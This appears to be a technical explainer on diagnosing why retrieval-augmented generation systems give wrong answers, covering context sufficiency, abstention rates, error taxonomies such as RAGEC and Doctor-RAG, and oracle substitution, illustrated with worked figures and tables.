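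A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives an example about the web's "404" error, which is supposedly named after a room 404 that held a database of error messages. If the question is which laboratory the room was in, a passage on why servers return this error is relevant but doesn't name the laboratory, while one that places the room at CERN is sufficient.

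To be sufficient, the context must also include every fact needed to reach the answer. A statement that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to conclude that Bob was born there too. Contradictory passages are insufficient unless they include information that settles the conflict.

Human experts used this definition to label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93.0% of their labels. Searching the context for the correct answer's wording matched 80.9%.

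Contexts that look relevant but lack a fact needed for the answer can be harder to judge. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names him as Bong Joon-ho and another gives his year of birth. If a passage about the film's awards replaces the second one, the context still looks relevant but no longer contains the year. Chen and colleagues gave judges pairs of contexts, one sufficient and one not. A frontier model ranked them correctly 78.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their method, which runs on small local models, scored 83.7%.

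### Splitting accuracy into two parts

If S means that the context is sufficient, a system's accuracy is

P(correct) = P(S) × P(correct given S) + P(not S) × P(correct given not S)

In the set of 115 pairs, 54.8% of contexts were sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84.1% of the questions correctly with sufficient context and 9.6% without it:

0.548 × 0.841 + 0.452 × 0.096 = 0.504

By the formula, accuracy would have risen by roughly 34 percentage points if every context had been sufficient and the model had kept its 84.1%. Eliminating the model's mistakes with sufficient context would have raised accuracy by about 9 points. The first estimate assumes that the questions without evidence were no harder than the others. The researchers built this set to test judges, so its share of insufficient contexts doesn't describe any real retriever.

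The percentages correspond to these counts.

| Context | Answer | Count | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Right | 53 | The system probably worked as intended |
| Sufficient | Not right | 10 (9 false, 1 abstention) | A generation fault |
| Insufficient | Right | 5 | Memory, luck or a good inference |
| Insufficient | Not right | 47 (21 false, 26 abstentions) | Evidence lost before generation |

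In the last row, the 26 abstentions were the best possible responses. The 21 false answers involve two faults, missing evidence and a model that answered anyway. Better retrieval might have produced the right answers, while a more cautious model would only have avoided the false ones.

Even with identical inputs, models differ in what share of their false answers come despite sufficient context. GPT-4o gave eight false answers with sufficient context and eight without. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave two with sufficient context and 19 without.

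When a model answers correctly without enough evidence, the answer counts as a success, so the retrieval failure is easy to overlook. On larger question sets, the best models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some answers came from memory. Others had a good chance of being right anyway, as when a question asked which of two bands had more members. Models also filled gaps in the passages, for example when these listed a film's actresses but not the television role the question asked about. Such answers will probably be rarer when the corpus holds private facts that no model has memorized.

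The judge's errors can make the generator look worse than it is. About 6.5% of the contexts that Gemini called sufficient were not. If the model failed on these as often as it does on other insufficient contexts, it would fail on about 21 of every 100 contexts labelled sufficient, of which 15 would be truly sufficient and six mislabelled. More than a quarter of the apparent generation faults would then be cases of missing evidence.

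### How often models guess

Models abstain less often when they receive passages. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Some of this drop is welcome because the passages often contain the answer, but models also guess when the passages don't contain it.

Current products differ greatly in how often they answer when the documents lack the answer. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three products on 1,000 questions in August. The corpus turned out to lack the answers to 18 questions, which they put to each product three times. Google's product answered in 53 of the 54 trials, OpenAI's in 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in nine. Google's and OpenAI's products were instructed in their prompts to decline if the documents didn't contain the answer.

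Ordinary accuracy scores don't show this difference. Over all 1,000 questions, each product was right 97% to 98% of the time when it answered. But 20 of the 53 answers that Google's product gave without evidence were false. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions is a small sample. Google's product also ran on a fast model with minimal reasoning.

Do Rosario and colleagues also used a score that makes guessing costly. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention earns nothing. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

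*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Answering has a positive expected score only if *p*, the model's chance of being right, is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4, a model should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. With no penalty, guessing never lowers the score. The researchers also counted every answer without evidence as wrong, even if it was true. Google's product came second of the three with a penalty of 1 and last with a penalty of 9.

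Telling the model to use only the supplied passages sometimes prevents unsupported claims. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) asked three-part questions and supplied material that often covered only one or two of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts. Adding one sentence that told the model to use only the material and point out any gaps reduced that rate to zero, and reduced the rate for the older Llama 3.1 8B from 90% to 6%.

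Chen and colleagues had much less success when they told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions, and refused up to 29.7% of the questions they could have answered. For many of the unanswerable questions, the documents lacked only one necessary fact. The models also had to answer in at most 24 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

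Models invent answers more often when the context is longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tests 35 models on questions about things the documents never mention. With 32,000 tokens of documents, seven models invented answers less than 10% of the time at their best settings. With 200,000 tokens, no model stayed below 10%. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), GLM-4.6's rate of invented answers rose from 10.2% to 78.6% as the context grew. A team that sends the model whole documents to avoid retrieval misses may therefore get more invented answers.

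A low rate of guessing can also come from excessive caution. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and their passages so that some became unanswerable and others became harder but still answerable. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason, such as a contradiction or a missing fact. The best model with one document refused correctly in 73.0% of cases, and the best with several documents did so in 47.4%. None of these studies included the strongest models of late 2026, whose error rates may be lower.

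A system can also search again before it abstains. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes Google's newer system, in which a model checks the passages and a draft answer for gaps. If a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds nothing on allergies, the system searches again for terms such as "rashes". It answered 90.1% of the questions in one test, but better planning and query writing also contributed to that result, so the effect of the check alone is unknown.

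### Common generation faults

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tested the generator separately by giving it the evidence along with irrelevant passages. Its 114 questions are about fictional companies and people, so models can't answer them from memory. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 87.2%.

Models often left out part of the answer. One question asked for the prices of meeting rooms at three companies, and the model reported only the basic fee for each. That was correct for two of them, but Company A's price list had notes that changed the price. The answer looked complete because it had a price for every company.

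GPT-5 and o4-mini generally chose the right steps but then made small arithmetic mistakes. Smaller models had trouble with dates and rankings. In one case, a passage reported that a company ranked second in 2025, one place higher than the year before. The models found both facts but couldn't work out that it had ranked third in 2024. Other apparent errors came from the grading, as when a model answered "500 MB" to a question that asked for gigabytes.

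A model can also attach a fact to the wrong person. Joren and colleagues describe a context with two people called Mia, one from New York who plays basketball and one from California who plays volleyball. If a user asks which sport the Mia from New York plays and the model answers volleyball, it has the right passages but has mixed up the two people. The mix-up between Kiran Kedlaya and Lenhard Ng in the Morgan Prize example was a real error of this kind, although the parser contributed to it.

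Sometimes a model relies on memory when the passage contradicts it. US law required labels for eight food allergens until 2023, when sesame became the ninth. A model with older training data might answer eight even if the passage lists all nine. This kind of error may be less common than early experiments suggested. Those experiments made crude changes to the passages, and later work found that models readily accept a contradiction if the text is coherent, according to the review in Setiawan (2026), *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*.

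When the passage doesn't answer the question, a model may answer with a plausible inference that the passage doesn't support. Some of Mohammadi's material on British visas explained that applicants pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to health care, but not what the surcharge covers. A model might conclude that paying it makes care free for the whole family.

A milder form of this fault remained after Mohammadi told the models to use only the material. They turned "most programmes require 6.5" on an English test into a firm requirement of 6.5. Such changes are hard to grade consistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 found added claims in 2% of the covered parts when it judged its own answers, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 17% of the same parts.

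Abstaining despite sufficient evidence is also a generation fault. Claude Sonnet 4 did this on 25.9% of the answerable questions in the test by Itai and colleagues, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. Nearly all the models failed when a large table was supplied as several chunks in random order, even though each chunk included the column headings. This is also a generation fault, because all the information was there, but putting the chunks back in order might be the easier fix.

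### What happens inside the model

The question, passages and answer show that a model failed to use the evidence, but not why. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (May 2026), Guo, Lin and colleagues looked for the reason in the model's internal calculations.

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it updates every token's representation, which is a list of numbers, using information from other tokens. Guo and colleagues drew an attribution graph for each answer. Each point in the graph is a token at a particular layer, and each arrow shows how strongly one representation contributed to another as the model produced the answer.

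To measure these contributions, they replaced part of each layer with a transcoder, a simpler component that represents the layer's activity with a small number of active units. They also fixed the attention pattern, which determines how much each token draws on the others. These changes make the calculation linear, so the total influence on the answer is the sum of the separate contributions.

The researchers compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama-3 8B on each of three sets of questions that require combining several facts. Graphs for right answers had longer chains of influence and more connections between tokens, while in graphs for wrong answers a few tokens had most of the influence. Qwen-3 8B showed the same pattern.

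These graphs don't separate generation faults from missing evidence, because the researchers sorted the answers only by whether they were right. Wrong answers may also come from harder questions. A second experiment, using 667 questions whose contexts deliberately mixed supporting and distracting passages, fits the problem better.

When the model answered correctly, the words of the question influenced one another more strongly in the early layers. When it failed, the question was more strongly linked in those layers to answer text taken from the passages. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model fails when it relies on text that resembles the question before it has determined what the question requires.

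One question was which character Florida Georgia Line's collaborator on "May We All" plays in the film *Country Strong*. The model identified the collaborator as Tim McGraw but answered with his name instead of his character's, James Canter.

The researchers then changed the model's attention while it was answering. In the early layers, they strengthened the links within the question and weakened those to the passages. In later layers, they strengthened the question's link to the text the model was writing. Accuracy on the mixed contexts rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, and the model now gave James Canter as its answer. This is some evidence that the pattern contributes to the errors, although most errors remained.

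The graphs can also help detect errors. Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 graphs from each question set and tested it on another 500, half of them from wrong answers. On average, the classifier was 11.53% more accurate than the model was at judging its own answers. This may be a relative gain, because the paper also describes the increase from 56.5% to 61.6% as 9%. The study didn't compare the classifier with any other detector, so it doesn't show whether the graphs work better than simpler methods. The method requires access to a model's internal calculations, so customers can't use it on models offered only as an online service.

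### When a wrong passage looks sufficient

The check for sufficient context uses the parsed text and accepts any plausible answer, even a false one. For example, the passage about room 404 counts as sufficient because it names a laboratory, although Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has dismissed the story as a myth.

Suppose a document says that 225 Merrow 4s were built, but the parser reads the number as 125. The chunk still gives a clear answer, so a judge rates it sufficient, and the generator copies the number. The answer doesn't match the ground truth, so the case goes in the row for generation faults, although the parser made the only mistake.

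Setiawan tested how readily models follow a passage that contains an error by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type. In one singer's biography, for example, he changed her name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the rest intact. Three small models were told to abstain if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the right passage was missing, but 41.6% when they received an altered one. Of the answers they gave with an altered passage, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct.

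Comparing each answer with the model's internal knowledge reduced the 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also rejected many correct answers, which takes away much of the benefit of retrieval.

During testing, when the correct answer is known, a team can check whether the passages support that answer, not just any answer. In the Merrow case, this check would show that the text contains 125 and not 225. It can still miss the error when the parser restores a contract's struck-out terms, because the correct terms are also in the text.

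## Error taxonomies and the rules that assign a failure to a stage

Engineers were tracing wrong answers to individual modules long before language models wrote the answers. *Performance Issues and Error Analysis in an Open-Domain Question Answering System* (Moldovan, Paşca and colleagues, 2003) tested a ten-module system on 1,460 questions from TREC, a series of public evaluations of text search. Five modules processed the question, two found documents and passages, and three picked out the answer. A mistake in an early module could look like a search failure. For example, if the fourth module had chosen "much" as a keyword for a question about how much it cost to rent a Volkswagen bug in 1966, the search engine would have missed the right passages despite searching correctly for the words it received. Moldovan and colleagues considered error analysis straightforward when modules run one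 after another, but much harder in their full system, which had feedback loops. *Looking Under the Hood* was narrower and tested two common techniques separately: matching words between question and sentence, and predicting what type of answer a question needs.

RAG systems have the same problem, but with fewer modules. Researchers have addressed it using taxonomies, which are lists of error types, and rules for assigning each failure to a stage.

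### Three taxonomies

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) proposed an early taxonomy for RAG in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. They drew their seven points from case studies in research, education and biomedicine, and concluded that developers can validate a RAG system only while it is running. Leung and colleagues later expanded the list to sixteen types in four stages.

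*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses only four error types, meant for agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. In a reasoning error, the agent has enough evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. In a retriever error, the query is sound but does not bring back the evidence. In a search error, the query is bad, for example because it contains a name the agent made up. In a format error, the answer is right in substance but does not exactly match the expected one, such as "27 years old" instead of "27".

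| Where the fault lies | Seven failure points | Sixteen types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus lacks the answer | Missing content | Left out | None |
| Parsing | None | None | None |
| Chunking | None | Chunks too small, chunks too large, context cut off | None |
| The search query | None | None | Search error |
| Retrieval | Missed the top-ranked documents | Missed retrieval, low relevance, semantic drift | Retriever error |
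| Reranking or final selection | Not in context | Low recall, low precision | None |
| Generation | Not extracted, incorrect specificity, incomplete | Eight types, including fabricated content and numerical errors | Reasoning error |
| Format of the answer | Wrong format | None | Format error |

None of the taxonomies here has a category for parsing errors. Leung and colleagues also exclude faults in the corpus, so their taxonomy doesn't cover two of the five false numbers about the Merrow 4, the outdated 210 and the garbled 22525.

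Leung and colleagues describe two failures that the taxonomies classify very differently. In one, the documents covered a company called Green Fields in 2018 but not its fundraising that December. When asked how much the company had raised, the system answered that it had raised nothing. The other is the question about typhoons in the Philippines, where the chunk with the answer mentioned only "the country" and the retriever did not return it.

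| Failure | Seven failure points | Sixteen types | Four types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Fields | Missing content | Abstention failure (generation) | Retriever error |
| Typhoons | Missed the top-ranked documents | Context cut off (chunking) | Retriever error |

Depending on which of the three verdicts on Green Fields it accepted, a team would look for more documents, work on the generator, or improve the search. Improving the search would waste time, because there was nothing to find. Jiao and colleagues tested their system on questions that have answers, so they have no error type for this case. Read literally, their rules assign the failure to the retriever whenever a sound query returns too little evidence.

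Even within one taxonomy, similar failures can be assigned to different stages. In four of Leung and colleagues' sixteen examples, the system answered a question that the documents couldn't answer. They put one under chunking, because the chunks contained so many side topics that the generator used unrelated material. They put another under reranking, because irrelevant chunks that mentioned New York ranked highly and the model concluded that a company was listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The other two are under generation. All four could count as abstention failures. Leung and colleagues accept that their types overlap, but counting failures by stage requires assigning each failure to one stage.

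### How RAGEC chooses a stage

Leung and colleagues automated this choice with a classifier called RAGEC (RAG Error Classification). GPT-4o first compares each answer with the correct one. For each answer GPT-4o judges wrong, RAGEC requires the ground-truth chunks, which contain information needed for the correct answer.

DragonBall, RAGEC's main set of test questions, identifies the documents that contain each answer but not the chunks. RAGEC therefore gives GPT-4o-mini the question, the correct answer and all the chunks from those documents, and asks which chunks are needed. It repeats this ten times and keeps the chunks that the model picks at least nine times. It then applies four rules in order to assign the failure to a stage.

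1. If there are no ground-truth chunks, or if more than half of them reached the generator, blame generation.
2. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped a ground-truth chunk that the retriever had found, blame reranking.
3. Otherwise, list the concepts in the question and count how many appear in at least one ground-truth chunk. If fewer than 80% do, blame chunking.
4. Otherwise, blame retrieval.

The first rule requires more than half of the chunks, not all, because several may state the same fact. It also covers questions without ground-truth chunks, on the assumption that these have no answer and the generator should have abstained. All four unanswerable examples would probably fall under this rule, including the two that the taxonomy puts under chunking and reranking.

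The third rule checks for bad cuts between chunks. If a cut separates a fact from the name of its subject, the chunk with the fact will lack one of the question's concepts. GPT-4o-mini lists the concepts and compares them with the chunk.

The next table applies the rules to failures that earlier sections described, assuming that each needed fact is in one chunk.

| Question | Ground-truth chunks that reached the generator | Next check | Verdict |
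|---|---|---|---|
| Which company reduced its liabilities more? | 2 of 2 | None needed | Generation |
| Did Price or Torres get the longer sentence? | 1 of 2 | The reranker dropped the other | Reranking |
| Why is the Philippines prone to typhoons? | 0 of 1 | The chunk contains 1 of 2 concepts | Chunking |
| How did Vanguard and Energex raise money? | At most 1 of 2 | The chunks contain all the concepts | Retrieval |

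In these cases the rules assign the error to the same stage as the researchers did. They are less reliable when a question needs three or more chunks. Leung and colleagues asked what sentences two defendants, M. Cooper and Y. Nelson, had received. The retriever found material on both cases but not the part with Nelson's sentence, and the answer covered only Cooper. The researchers count this as a retrieval error. But if the question had three ground-truth chunks and the retriever returned two of them, RAGEC would assign the error to generation, even though the generator never received the missing fact.

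### The joined cells under RAGEC

Suppose the Merrow page has the table but not the sentence about the 225th and last aircraft. The generator receives the chunk with the joined number 22525 and copies that number.

GPT-4o-mini is now given the correct answer, 225, and must judge whether the chunk is needed to answer the question. RAGEC attributes the error to generation whichever way the model judges. The model might select the chunk because this is clearly where the page covers production, in which case every ground-truth chunk reached the generator. Or it might reject the chunk because 225 doesn't appear there as a separate number, which leaves no ground-truth chunks. If it selects the chunk in six of the ten runs, that is too few for the chunk to count as ground truth, so RAGEC still attributes the error to generation.

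RAGEC next prompts GPT-4o-mini to classify the generation error, giving it the question, both answers and the chunks. The closest of the eight types is probably "numerical error", which includes misrepresenting numbers from the documents, but the generator reproduced the number in its chunk exactly.

A parsing rule would have to come before the other four. If the correct answer is on the original page but missing from the parsed text, the parser is the first thing to suspect. Checking this requires a copy of the page as a reader sees it.

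### Rules that check in a different order

*RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that runs many combinations of chunk size, embedding model and reranker on the same questions and compares how each combination fails. The tool uses a version of the seven failure points and follows the evidence forwards, whereas RAGEC works backwards from the generator.

RAGExplorer's test set has 2,556 questions about news articles. Many of the questions combine facts from several articles, and the test set marks the exact sentences that support each answer. Before it looks at this evidence, RAGExplorer checks for two special cases. If the question has no answer and the system gives one, the failure is "missing content". If the output breaks the required format, the failure is "wrong format". RAGExplorer then uses the marked sentences to classify the remaining wrong answers.

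1. If fewer than 70% of the marked sentences are among the candidates for reranking, the failure is "missed the top-ranked documents".
2. If enough are among the candidates but fewer than 70% reach the generator, it is "not in context".
3. If all of them reach the generator, it is "not extracted".
4. In the remaining cases, a language model chooses between "incorrect specificity", "incomplete" and "unknown".

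Because their thresholds differ, RAGEC and RAGExplorer can assign the same failure to different stages. The table assumes that each marked sentence is in its own chunk.

| Evidence that reached the generator | RAGEC | RAGExplorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 (50%) | An earlier stage | An earlier stage |
| 2 of 3 (67%) | Generation | An earlier stage |
| 3 of 4 (75%) | Generation | Generation or unknown |
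| 4 of 4 (100%) | Generation | Generation |

Tian and colleagues chose a threshold of 70% instead of 100% because systems often answered correctly with only part of the evidence. But the rule applies only to wrong answers, and when a question combines several facts, the one missing sentence may be why the answer was wrong. If the search retrieves three of four evidence sentences, RAGExplorer cannot classify the error as a search failure, whatever the fourth sentence contained.

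RAGExplorer would probably classify the garbled Merrow table differently. If the marked evidence is the original table row and RAGExplorer searches the chunks for that text, it will find none of the evidence and label the failure "missed the top-ranked documents", even though the retriever ranked the right chunk first. Doctor-RAG would probably also classify the failure as a retrieval error. It uses a language model to judge whether the retrieved text supports the correct answer, and 22525 hardly supports 225. Because the query was sound, its rules then assign the failure to the retriever. The same parsing fault would thus count as a generation error in one system and as a retrieval error in the other two.

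Tian and colleagues tested RAGExplorer with case studies and interviews. Four experts rated its view of failure types 4.75 out of 5 on average, although one found the definitions of those types confusing. The ratings show that the experts found the view useful, but not that it classifies failures correctly.

Doctor-RAG also covers agents that search several times, but its rules for them conflict. Suppose an agent first searches for a person it has made up, then sends a sound query that finds nothing useful. Under the rule in the paper's main text, the earliest error decides the type, so this is a search error. The detailed algorithm in the appendix classifies it as a retriever error, because a single sound query that fails is enough. Any count of the two types depends on which version the labelling model followed.

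### How often RAGEC agrees with people

Leung and colleagues ran RAGEC on the 3,108 English questions in DragonBall, which cover finance, law and medicine. GPT-4o judged 832 answers wrong. The researchers examined 406 of these and confirmed that 377 were wrong. The other 29, about 7%, were correct. This check can't show how many errors GPT-4o missed, because it didn't include answers GPT-4o had accepted.

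The researchers also assigned each of the 377 errors to the earliest stage that failed. The rows below show their labels, and the columns show RAGEC's.

| Human label | Chunking | Retrieval | Reranking | Generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
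| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

The diagonal contains the 218 cases in which RAGEC and the humans agreed, which is 57.8%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If someone shuffled RAGEC's verdicts among the 377 errors, the expected agreement would be

*pₑ* = (77 × 83 + 161 × 127 + 46 × 45 + 93 × 122) ÷ 377² = 0.283

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it is

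κ = (0.578 − 0.283) ÷ (1 − 0.283) = 0.41

A rule that assigned every failure to retrieval would match 161 of the 377 human labels, or 42.7%. RAGEC's checks improve on that agreement rate by about 15 percentage points.

RAGEC attributed 122 failures to generation, and humans agreed in only 62 of those cases, about half. They attributed 40 of the others to retrieval, ten to chunking and ten to reranking. Humans agreed with 67% of RAGEC's retrieval verdicts, 59% of its chunking verdicts and 49% of its reranking verdicts.

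The order of the rules probably explains part of the bias against the generator. The humans looked for the earliest fault, but RAGEC assigns the failure to generation whenever more than half of the evidence has reached the generator. If the retriever missed one of three chunks and the generator misread another, the humans would assign the failure to retrieval and RAGEC would assign it to generation.

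Checking the stages from first to last worked less well. When Leung and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini about one stage at a time, beginning with chunking, agreement fell to 47.5%. The model never identified a chunking error correctly, because it had to judge the chunks without knowing what happened to them later. When they gave the model all the information at once and asked it to choose one of the sixteen error types, agreement on the stage was 41.1%, slightly worse than always blaming retrieval.

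RAGEC's 57.8% may be a little too high as an estimate for new data, since the researchers chose its design partly because it matched these labels best. The labels are also imperfect. The researchers did all the labeling themselves, because the task requires expertise in RAG, and they don't report how often two of them agreed. If experts agree with one another only 75% of the time, 57.8% is a much better result than it seems when compared with 100%. The classifier also ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. A newer one would probably pick the ground-truth chunks more accurately, but the rules would still attribute the joined cells to the generator.

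RAGEC's exact error type matched the human label in 40.3% of cases. Most of the mismatches came from a wrong stage, which rules out the right type. When the stage was right, the type was also right about 70% of the time (40.3 ÷ 57.8).

RAGEC prompts a model for the error type ten times and takes the most common answer. For 76% of the 832 errors, at least eight of the ten answers were the same. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because all ten runs start from the same stage verdict and the model may repeat a mistake.

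Jiao and colleagues report a much higher figure, 81.3%, for the model that classifies failures in Doctor-RAG. But they compared its output with labels from a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, which had also produced its training examples, so the figure measures how well the small model learned to imitate the large one. Jiao and colleagues write that they checked AI-assisted annotations by hand, but they don't report how often people agreed with the labels. The small model matched the larger one on only 62.0% of search errors, its lowest rate, and usually mistook the rest for retriever errors.

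RAGEC, RAGExplorer and Doctor-RAG all need the correct answer, so they can sort failures on test questions but not on new questions from users.

### Why published shares differ

Studies also disagree about which stage causes the most failures. In RAGEC's verdicts on the English DragonBall questions, three stages are nearly level: generation has 32.7% of the errors, retrieval 31.5% and chunking 28.7%, with only 7.1% for reranking. (The paper prints 29.7% for chunking, but its own counts give 28.7%.)

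Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding*, report a very different split. They examined 200 wrong answers by ThreadRAG, their system for questions that combine several facts, and attributed 74.5% to retrieval, 21.0% to the language model and 4.5% to their method for selecting evidence. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TASR-RAG*, found almost the opposite, with 64.5% of failures occurring after retrieval and reranking.

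| System and questions | Failures | Before generation | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGEC on DragonBall, English | 832 | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| RAGEC on DragonBall, Chinese | 1,284 | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| RAGEC on CLAPnq | 1,222 | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| ThreadRAG on HotpotQA | 200 | 79.0% | 21.0% |
| Doctor-RAG on three question sets | 3,131 | 74.6% | 25.4% |
| TaSR-RAG | A sample | 35.5% | 64.5% |

Much of the gap between ThreadRAG and TaSR-RAG could come from the choice of cases. Sun and colleagues wanted to find faults in the later steps of their own system, so they inspected only errors in which the retriever had found the evidence.

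The same selection would make the language model, rather than retrieval, the main cause of failure in ThreadRAG's results. Retrieval caused 149 of its 200 wrong answers, or about 75%. Of the remaining 51, the language model caused 42, or 82%. The first percentage is more useful to someone deciding what to improve in the whole system, and the second to someone who already has a good retriever.

Li and colleagues define a retrieval failure as one in which the search found no document with supporting evidence, and a model failure as one in which the model had the complete evidence. Questions in HotpotQA typically need facts from two articles, so if the search found only one of them, neither definition fits. The researchers most likely counted such cases as retrieval failures. They also had a reason to attribute few failures to their own component, since they cite the result as evidence that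 the component works.

Error taxonomies assign badly written queries to different stages. In ThreadRAG, a language model picks the names to search for, and if it picks the wrong ones, the missing evidence looks like a retrieval failure. In TaSR-RAG, a model splits the question into smaller ones, and Sun and colleagues count bad splits as generation errors. Doctor-RAG puts bad queries in a separate category, search errors, which make up 22.4% of its 3,131 failures. Retriever errors make up another 52.2%. The combined 74.6% is almost the same as ThreadRAG's share for retrieval, but nearly a third of it is search errors, which began with the model's own reasoning.

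Strict grading increases the number of failures assigned to generation. Format errors, in which the answer was right but worded differently from the reference answer, make up 12.0% of Doctor-RAG's failures. In TaSR-RAG, a third of the generation errors were failures to extract the exact answer, often because of an abbreviation or a date format. A grader that compared meanings would have accepted some of these answers.

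The share of errors assigned to each stage also depends on the test questions, even with the same classifier. Leung and colleagues found no chunking errors on CLAPnq, a set of questions about Wikipedia, because its makers had already divided the articles into self-contained paragraphs that answer the questions. With no chunking errors and fewer retrieval errors, generation accounted for 76.4% of the total. On the Chinese half of DragonBall, reranking errors affected 11.1% of questions, against 1.9% in English. The system used the same reranker and embedding model for both languages, and the embedding model was made for English, so the difference may reflect how poorly these models handle Chinese.

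The share of failures in each category can shift even when accuracy hardly changes. In one of RAGExplorer's case studies, an expert compared chunks that overlapped by 200 units of text with chunks that didn't overlap. The two versions got almost the same number of questions right. Without overlap, the evidence was more often among the candidates but also more often ranked too low to reach the generator, so fewer failures counted as missed documents and more counted as "not in context".

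Finally, RAGEC's mistakes distort the near-even split on DragonBall. The 377 human labels allow a rough correction. For example, the human labelers moved 40 of RAGEC's 122 generation verdicts to retrieval, so about a third of its other generation verdicts probably belong there too. The table applies such corrections to all 832 errors.

| Stage | RAGEC's verdicts | After correction |
|---|---|---|
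| Chunking | 28.7% | 24% |
| Retrieval | 31.5% | 42% |
| Reranking | 7.1% | 10% |
| Generation | 32.7% | 24% |

The correction assumes that RAGEC made the same kinds of mistakes on the errors nobody checked. If it did, retrieval caused far more failures than any other stage, and generation, which narrowly led in RAGEC's count, caused about as many as chunking.

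## Finding the cause by replacing one stage at a time

RAGEC and similar tools assign a failure to a stage by examining the record of a single run. But calling a stage decisive means that the answer would have been right if that stage had worked. The record doesn't show what would have happened, so the direct way to test the claim is to correct that stage and rerun the rest of the system.

Suppose the trace for a wrong answer about the Merrow 4 shows that the reranker dropped a useful page. That may not have caused the error, because the generator might have misread the page anyway, and the reranker may drop similar pages for hundreds of questions that the system answers correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished log is not enough to tell a cause from a coincidence. They cite a study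 of teams of AI agents in which poor checking of results, a supposed type of failure, was also frequent in successful runs.

### Oracle substitution step by step

Oracle substitution replaces a stage's output with the ground truth, so it requires a correct output for each stage and a way to start the system in the middle. The following procedure is for a system that searches parsed text and then extracts values from the passages it finds.

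1. Rerun the system several times with nothing changed, to see how often it gets the answer right by chance.
2. Replace the parser's output with a perfect transcription, and rerun everything after parsing.
3. Keep the transcription, replace the retrieved passages with the right ones, and rerun extraction and generation.
4. Replace the extracted values with the right ones, and rerun only the generator.

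The table shows what should happen to four of the false answers about the Merrow 4, if each has only one fault.

| Original answer | Perfect transcription | Right passages too | Right values too | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22525 | 225 | 225 | 225 | Parsing |
| 140 | 140 | 225 | 225 | Retrieval |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 225 | Extraction |
| 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | Generation |

The order of replacement matters because supplying a correct output late in the pipeline hides every earlier fault. A tester who first gave the generator the right values would fix the first three answers at once, but would learn only that the generator had not caused the errors.

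The wrong answers after each replacement are also worth recording. If a perfect transcription changes 22525 to 250, the answer is still wrong, but the change shows that the parser had affected it.

The fifth false answer, 210, came from an outdated page. If the corpus also holds a newer page, supplying that page in step 3 changes the answer to 225, which shows that retrieval was at fault. If there is no newer page, extraction was right to return 210, and a tester who substituted 225 at step 4 anyway would wrongly blame extraction for a fault in the source.

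Sun and colleagues carried out step 2 when they compared ten parsers with a human transcription. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) applies the method to a different task, in which GPT-4.1 had to decide whether a clinical text contained an error, find the wrong sentence and correct it. When the researchers told the model which sentence was wrong, its corrections were more accurate, which suggests that it had made some bad corrections because it hadn't found the error. However, the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because those without this help cover the whole test set and those with it cover only part.

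Step 1 is easy to skip, but the results can be misleading without it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collected 62 failed runs in which AI agents had handled refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. When Canale and Soulis restarted these runs at a random step and corrected nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. A useless correction would therefore have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures.

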